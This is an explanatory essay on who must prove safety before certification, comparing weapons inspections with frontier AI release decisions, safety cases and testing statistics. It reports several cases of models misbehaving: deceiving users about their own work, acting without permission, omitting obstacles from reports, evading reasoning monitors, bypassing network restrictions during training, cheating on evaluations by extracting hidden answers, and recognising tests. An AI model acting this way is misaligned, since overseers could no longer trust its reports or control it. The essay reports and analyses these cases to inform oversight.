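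Satellites can only partly replace inspections. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. Grossi told the Security Council that satellite monitoring was no substitute for access on the ground, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

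Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to account for all the uranium. If they found nine-tenths of the 440.9 kg, the missing tenth could contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity. Iran might say that bombs had scattered the missing material or buried it out of reach. That could be true, but inspectors might be unable to check it, as with the Syrian stockpiles that Israel bombed.

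### What a revisable certificate needs

A revisable certificate should state what it covers and when it was issued. For the country with the 20 missing shells, it might state that by 1 June inspectors had watched the destruction of 100 shells and searched 30 of 40 depots, but couldn't account for the other 20 shells. The authority could add that it accepted the remaining risk as long as monitoring continued. If someone later found a shell, nobody could fairly accuse the inspectors of having claimed that none remained.

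The authority also needs to say in advance what would reopen the case. New physical evidence is an obvious trigger, as when poliovirus was found again in Nigeria. A more suspicious reading of the old evidence shouldn't be enough, because a state gains little from a certificate if its opponents can reopen the case whenever they like. A credible report of a hidden depot might justify a new inspection without suspending the certificate.

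Loss of access should be a separate reason to reopen a case. If only the discovery of a weapon could reopen it, a state could protect its certificate by expelling the inspectors who might discover one. The authority might suspend the certificate if inspectors had no access for 60 days. Suspension would not be an accusation, and the authority could restore the certificate once inspectors had returned and repeated the necessary checks.

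Finally, someone has to be able to act on a trigger. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, stopped permanent members from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. It ended the earlier UN resolutions against Iran once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken agreed steps (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). But if a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old measures would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which a permanent member could veto.

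This power was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted, even if the IAEA had not drawn the broader conclusion. Britain, France and Germany used it that August, and six earlier resolutions came back into force in September. Iran, Russia and China reject their return as invalid. When Grossi briefed the Council in October 2026, members had to vote on whether to adopt the agenda, and Russia and China voted against it, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but the IAEA still cannot check whether it has.

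## Who must show that an AI system is safe before release

In disarmament, a state makes its case, inspectors check it and a political body decides. A company that wants to release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) usually does all three jobs itself. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a regulator's approval before release.

### How a company decides

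Most of the large developers follow a safety policy they wrote themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

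OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines two levels of dangerous capability in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

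Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI runs tests that stand in for the dangerous ability and fixes in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. It also considers other evidence, such as results from experts who try to misuse the model. It then adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is too high, the company doesn't release the model without further protection. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

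The meaning of "acceptable" is less clear. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But its rules for accepting risk set no probability of such an incident above which the company must hold a model back, so two careful managers could read the same results and reach opposite decisions.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

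Test results are often ambiguous. A model may answer hard questions about viruses and still be little use to someone in a laboratory. Anthropic had this problem in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. One of the company's thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed this threshold. It had not established that Opus 4 did, but it could not rule it out, so it released the model under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. These included filters for dangerous biological requests and better protection against theft of the model.

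OpenAI has done the same. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI describes these as cases where it was "unable to rule out" that a model had reached a threshold, even without direct evidence that it had.

GPT-6 Astra received the highest rating so far to begin as a precaution. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical for cybersecurity, and on 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that it was. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by then the company had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back much of its work on Astra until that work met a tougher security standard.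 After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, so the precaution was justified. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

Under this rule, the developer bears the burden of proving that a model is not dangerous, because a model is treated as dangerous when there is doubt. A developer that fails to prove this only has to add safeguards and can still release the model.

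Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon, and that releasing such a model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Withholding the model would lose 5 units of benefit. Safeguards would prevent 90 per cent of the harm but cause a loss of 2 units, mostly from computing expenses and refused harmless requests. The expected loss is 10 units for releasing the model without safeguards, 5 for withholding it, and 2 + 1 = 3 for releasing it with safeguards. The company should therefore release the model with safeguards, even though it is probably harmless without them. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the expected loss from releasing the model with them would be 2 + 5 = 7 units, and the company should withhold it.

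The decision therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, and the rule for doubtful cases is much less clear for safeguards. OpenAI says it allows for safety margins, but it has not promised to withhold a model whenever it can't rule out that the safeguards will fail. No company could keep such a promise and still release a powerful model. In practice, OpenAI's managers decide how much doubt about the safeguards to accept.

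### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

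This is the closest AI equivalent to a withheld certificate. It is good evidence that a company's own reviewers can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they could stop a profitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a harder case, for professional use on 17 November, with a Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for biology. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, which concerns the ability to help build better models. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as people intended, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work.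 In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Both decisions seem to have relied on a comparison with the previous model. OpenAI held back the model that had clearly got worse and released the one that was about the same. The test is practical, but it assumes that the previous model was safe enough. Comparing each model only with the one before could also miss a large decline that builds up through several small ones.

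Shelving a model does not get rid of it. OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risks. Someone could still steal the model, and the company's own staff may use it every day.

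### Pausing before the model is finished

Because a model can do harm before its release, companies have also begun to ask for evidence during training. In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. This was far from a working rule. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

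On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration fault to get around its network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November, the company had introduced a safety-case process that required stronger evidence of a model's behaviour throughout training, and it accepted that this would slow its releases.

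Anthropic had moved the other way in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This has some logic, because a careful company that stops may let a careless one overtake it. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the change doesn't increase the overall risk. But these exceptions make the standard of proof depend partly on what competitors do, so a model that fails could pass a few months later without any new evidence about its safety.

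Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January so that it could improve the model's security and behaviour. The delay applied only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

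Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that only the company decides when the work is good enough. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus makes the delay more credible but doesn't show whether six weeks was long enough.

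### The applicant as judge

A developer that certifies its own model sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and earns the revenue from the model. Even if all its staff are honest, the company has reason to accept more risk than the public would.

If a false certificate would do fifty times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, an authority that counted all the harm would certify a system only if the probability that it was safe exceeded about 98 per cent. Suppose a company bears the whole loss from holding back its product but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, through lawsuits and lost customers. A false certificate is then only five times as harmful to the company as a wrongful refusal, and its threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the courts made it bear half the harm, the threshold would rise to about 96 per cent. Liability therefore helps, as long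 as victims can prove what caused their injuries and the company can afford to pay, which few companies could do after a pandemic.

Self-certification has one advantage because the developer knows its model better than any outsider. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, and a regulator with a fixed list of tests might have missed them. A company could keep this advantage and still let someone else check its conclusions. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators who have access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These evaluators can find mistakes and disagree with the staff, but unless they can also block a release, the company still decides whether its own model is safe.

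### What the law requires

| Rule | What a developer must do before release | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and document the work. No approval needed. | The European Commission can investigate, fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model. No approval needed. | The state can seek fines for breaches, including breaches of the developer's own framework. |
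| Illinois's SB 315 | No approval needed. | Independent audits from 2028. |
| White House accord | Nothing legally binding. | Voluntary outside audits. |

The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than a certain amount of computing, and the burden of proof is on a developer that wants an exception. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, as METR quotes it, they are to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers who follow the code also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

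The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and, if necessary, have the model taken off the market. These powers give developers a strong reason to prepare good evidence in advance. But a developer can release a model without first persuading the Commission that it is safe, and the model stays available until the Commission acts.

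SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them may break the law. However, the company chooses what to commit to, and a vague commitment carries less legal risk than a precise one. It can also change the commitment later if it publishes the new version with an explanation.

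An audit can reveal that a company skipped a test its framework required, but not necessarily whether the test was any good or whether the company was right to accept the remaining risk. How much Illinois's audits reveal will depend largely on whether the auditors check a company's paperwork or the reasoning behind its decisions.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom reports that he argued it would be enough to endanger the public if a single company broke its voluntary commitments.

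### The case for affirmative safety

In the 2024 paper *Affirmative safety*, Akash Wasil and co-authors argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities, including development as well as release, keep risks below limits set by a regulator. Under their proposal, a developer that could not show this would not be allowed to proceed, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. American law places roughly the same burden on a company applying to run a nuclear reactor.

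The reasons for putting the burden on an inspected state mostly apply to an AI developer too. The developer holds the training records, controls access to the model and decides what to test. It also has more influence over the danger than a regulator does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In some ways the case is stronger than it was for Iraq. A developer, like a reactor company, can know the rule from the start, and it loses only a product if it cannot show that the model is safe, although people who would have benefited from the model also lose something.

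Developers now support part of this. In June 2026 Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they enter service, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national safety requirements. But mandatory rules don't necessarily put the burden of proof on the developer. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international standards but said they would not automatically create licences or reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

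Anthropic's own proposals differ on who must show that a model is safe. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers and that *Politico* obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If the evidence were unclear, its developer could release it. The draft would also let laboratories pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, though an evaluator might still worry about being hired again.

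Amodei's essay of 30 November suggested something closer to affirmative safety. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that exceeded certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A regulator would then need to show only that the model was highly capable, and wouldn't have to predict an imminent disaster. Such a law's effect would still depend on who had to prove that the safeguards matched the model's capabilities. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. The proposal did not settle how to enforce this.

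Congress had enacted neither idea by the end of November. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats took control of both houses in January.

### No agreed measure

A developer can't prove that a risk is below a limit if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI has suggested basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement that comes from letting a model reason step by step. It also reports that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code,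 so outsiders can't verify them. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether the safeguards worked.

The objection is a good reason not to write a precise number into law yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because the blueprint's obligations depend on prerequisites it does not state. If a law demanded proof that nobody could yet judge, developers would be in much the same position as Iraq was before the Security Council required its remaining tasks to be "clearly defined and precise".

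But poor measurement doesn't make a model safer, and someone still has to bear the risk of being wrong. If the law puts the burden of proof on the government, the government has the same poor measurement tools and less access. OpenAI says shared standards could define high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A regulator could start with narrower claims, such as that a developer can reliably monitor what its model does, which is where OpenAI would set the first threshold.

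### The cost of delay

Delaying a release can also do harm. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers in November. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If a regulator had held the model back for a year, attackers might have found some of those flaws first. Restricted release may be a partial answer, since a developer might have to prove less to release a model to a few known users than to everyone.

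Safeguards are expensive too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing than the work it monitors. A company that runs such monitoring while its rivals don't will fall behind, which is the main argument for applying the rule to all of them. But the rule doesn't help with rivals abroad. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants stricter export controls on chips to protect that lead, so that American companies have time to be careful.

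Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that this would be enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

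If Lifland is right, a strict burden of proof would effectively ban the most capable new systems for several years, and supporters of affirmative safety should be prepared to defend that. A regulator under pressure to keep up with China might instead accept weaker proof, and its certificates would then be little evidence that a system was safe.

### Entrenching the large firms

A rule that requires expensive evidence may protect the companies that can already afford it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this complaint about Amodei's proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as arguing that the established laboratories would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei offered no way to control the officials who could block a model.

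Lehane answers the first complaint by proposing that the requirements cover only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories, not start-ups and small developers. This would protect most small firms, but not one about to catch up with the leaders, just when its competition would matter most. Public funding for independent tests could reduce the cost for such a firm. A lower standard of proof would be harder to justify, because a dangerous model from a small company can do as much harm as one from OpenAI.

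Le Pogam's worry about officials is reasonable too. A regulator that can reject any model without giving reasons could favour one company or punish another for its politics. Published criteria, written decisions and a right of appeal would limit this, and reactor licensing already has versions of all three. But they work best when the criteria are clear, so without an agreed measure it is harder to restrain both the regulator and the developer.

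## What evidence about an AI system can establish

Before a company or regulator approves a model's release, someone has to reason from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. A safety case sets out that reasoning. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

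### A safety case for one claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a model cannot do a certain dangerous task. Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

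Nobody could support a claim as broad as "this model is safe". The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. The developer therefore states the context, including the model's version, tools, safeguards and users, and then splits the main claim into sub-claims that it can test.

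Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot gives novices no material help with a biological weapon. It might define "material" as more than doubling a novice's chance of success compared with using the internet alone. The claim would apply to the current model, offered with filters through the company's own website to people with no laboratory training.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
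| Even without filters, the model adds little to what a novice can do with the internet. | A trial comparing novices with and without the model | The novices may have been bad at using the model. |
| The filters block most of the help the model could give. | Experts' attempts to get round the filters | A user may split a dangerous question into several that look harmless. |
| The company would notice misuse in time to stop it. | Monitoring records and practice drills | The user may already have learned enough. |

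A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine the case if it were justified, much like an unresolved issue in disarmament. The company has to answer each defeater, narrow its claim, or record that it accepts the remaining risk. British safety regulation lets a company accept a risk when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

The company also has to explain how the sub-claims fit together. If the model really adds little or the filters work perfectly, the other sub-claim hardly matters as long as nobody steals the model. But a thief could run a copy without the filters, so only the sub-claim that the model adds little offers any protection against theft. Lee and colleagues similarly separate claims about what a model cannot do from claims about the controls around it.

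### Faults in the safety cases so far

Feakins and colleagues, who approach AI from safety engineering, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. One template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the weapons example, the equivalent would be citing a low score on a biology exam without explaining why exam scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory.

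Their larger complaint is that most AI safety cases come too late in development. These cases try to show that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers do test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development.

For a model that might help with weapons, the developer would start with the training data, the source of the dangerous knowledge. There is too much data to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. This doesn't always work, so the developer adds another safeguard and records the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues want the case to cover all these steps and what the developer will do after release.

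They also find that many papers define hazards poorly. Some count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That definition leaves unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard before it can do harm on that scale, and who should decide.

Lee and colleagues found related faults in a review of 112 studies collected by August 2025. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many also didn't state whether their evidence was independent, recent or reproducible, and at most 10 per cent of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring in operation. Nearly all the studies were academic papers, so the review is better evidence about research than about companies' internal documents.

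Some critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss one of them, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. There is some reason to worry, because people who have to argue that their own product is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. The reply is that a proper safety case makes developers collect evidence about risks from the start. That is true, but developers may still be tempted to stop looking. Letting outsiders add defeaters would help, because the developer then couldn't choose which doubts to answer.

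### What failure-free testing shows

By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent, representative trials without a failure. Three million requests to a chatbot are affordable. Aircraft software engineers faced a much harder version of this problem and thought carefully about what testing can show.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

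Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers removed six bugs, and the program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for the flight system, and the last one would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

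Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a perfect test record should give. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester had no earlier reason to think it either good or bad, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. By the same formula, a chatbot that has handled three million requests without a failure has an even chance of failing in the next three million, which it will handle in less than five minutes if it receives a billion requests a day.

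A developer with enough computers could run three billion trials instead. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible. But they thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

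People can't read three billion answers from an AI system, so its developer would probably use another model to mark them. If the marker misses half of the dangerous answers at random, three million clean results show only that the failure rate is below about two in a million. If the marker never detects a certain kind of dangerous answer, more trials won't reveal it. The trials may also not be independent, since a million rewordings of one question could all succeed or fail for the same reason.

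The requests used to test a model may not be representative, because someone who wants a weapon won't send a random sample of ordinary requests. That person will try one trick after another and keep any that work. A model could fail on one ordinary request in a billion and still fail every time for someone who has found the right wording.

Developers often cite their use of several safeguards as evidence of safety. Suppose a filter and the model's own training to refuse each fail on one dangerous request in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards will fail together on one request in a million. But suppose all the failures come from the 1 per cent of requests that are cleverly worded, and each safeguard independently misses 10 per cent of those. Each still fails on one request in 1,000 overall, but they now fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood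 and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A software repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident that this hadn't happened except by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining can likewise change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend, so three million failure-free trials of last month's version are only indirect evidence about this month's.

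### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that people can be very confident in a system after a feasible test only if they were already very confident before it. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a program has no faults, and that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean trials, they can be about 95 per cent sure that it has no faults. But if the faulty version would fail only once in a million uses, the same trials leave the probability at about 50 per cent.

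Evidence that an AI system is safe could come from its developer's record. If a method has produced an acceptable system every time in n attempts, and nobody knew beforehand how good the method was, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, which is far too low for a system that could kill thousands of people. Even this figure assumes that the next system is similar to the earlier ones, but a company usually releases a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't.

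Mathematical proof can give much greater confidence, but only about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and there is no agreed formal description of what counts as helping someone make a weapon. Design evidence is also weaker for AI than for aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft engineers work from a specification, whereas AI developers often discover a model's abilities after training it.

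Combining different kinds of evidence helps, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to help dramatically. In 2011 they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini was still asking what regulators should make of expensive analyses that conclude accidents are sufficiently improbable but are "so often wrong".

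Some claims about AI systems don't need this kind of reliability. If a model can't answer basic questions about biology, a company can make a very strong case that it won't help anyone build a biological weapon. To show that a model doesn't double novices' chance of success, researchers can compare a group that uses the model with one that doesn't, without running millions of trials.

### The novice biology trial

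*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks were individually harmless but together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

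Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A company could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference, and use this to support the first sub-claim in its safety case.

However, the trial was unlikely to detect an effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting this. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should still put the chance of doubling at about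 40 per cent.

The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent. People with AI also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of people with AI than without it completed the step.

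This is evidence that the models probably helped a little but not enormously. Whether it supports the company's claim depends on the definition of "material". If material help meant tripling the chance of success on a typical task, the trial would be fairly good evidence against it. But the company chose doubling, which is inside the interval, so the trial can't settle the question. If the company had left "material" undefined, it could have chosen a definition after seeing the results.

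The trial also shows why the missing argument in some safety cases matters. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Yet leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, and someone who saw only those scores might have expected a large effect in the laboratory.

But many participants didn't use the models fully. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the models, and the group had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined person might do better. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are also well over a year old, so a developer can't simply cite the trial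 in the safety case for a new model.

### A measurement that depends on the scoring

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to rule out the model reliably doing a week's work unaided.

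In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
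| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

None of the three methods is obviously right. A student who copies exam answers hasn't shown whether they could have passed honestly. Similarly, counting a model's cheating as failure may make the model look less capable than it is. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a way to cheat can take considerable skill, which could itself be dangerous.

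METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be correct, but it depends much more on what METR already had reason to expect than on the test. Readers of a safety case that cited only "an independent evaluation" would not be able to tell how little the conclusion depended on the test.

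### When a model fails to show an ability

If a model designs a working weapon in a test, that proves it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out, for example because they worded the task badly, gave the model too little time or left out a tool it needed. The model might also have refused to try, which shows something about its safeguards but little about what it could do without them.

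When an AI system fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is reassuring only if the test would probably have revealed the ability if the system had it, just as a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found what it was looking for. Developers often report the score without estimating this probability, so readers can't tell how strongly the result suggests that the system lacks the ability.

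Some models can also tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that evaluations are the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, and that a model which recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), researchers have linked this recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. If a model can recognise tests, its results are weaker evidence about its behaviour after release, however many trials of the same kind are run, much as a search is weaker evidence if the state knows where inspectors always look.

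### How developers can strengthen the evidence

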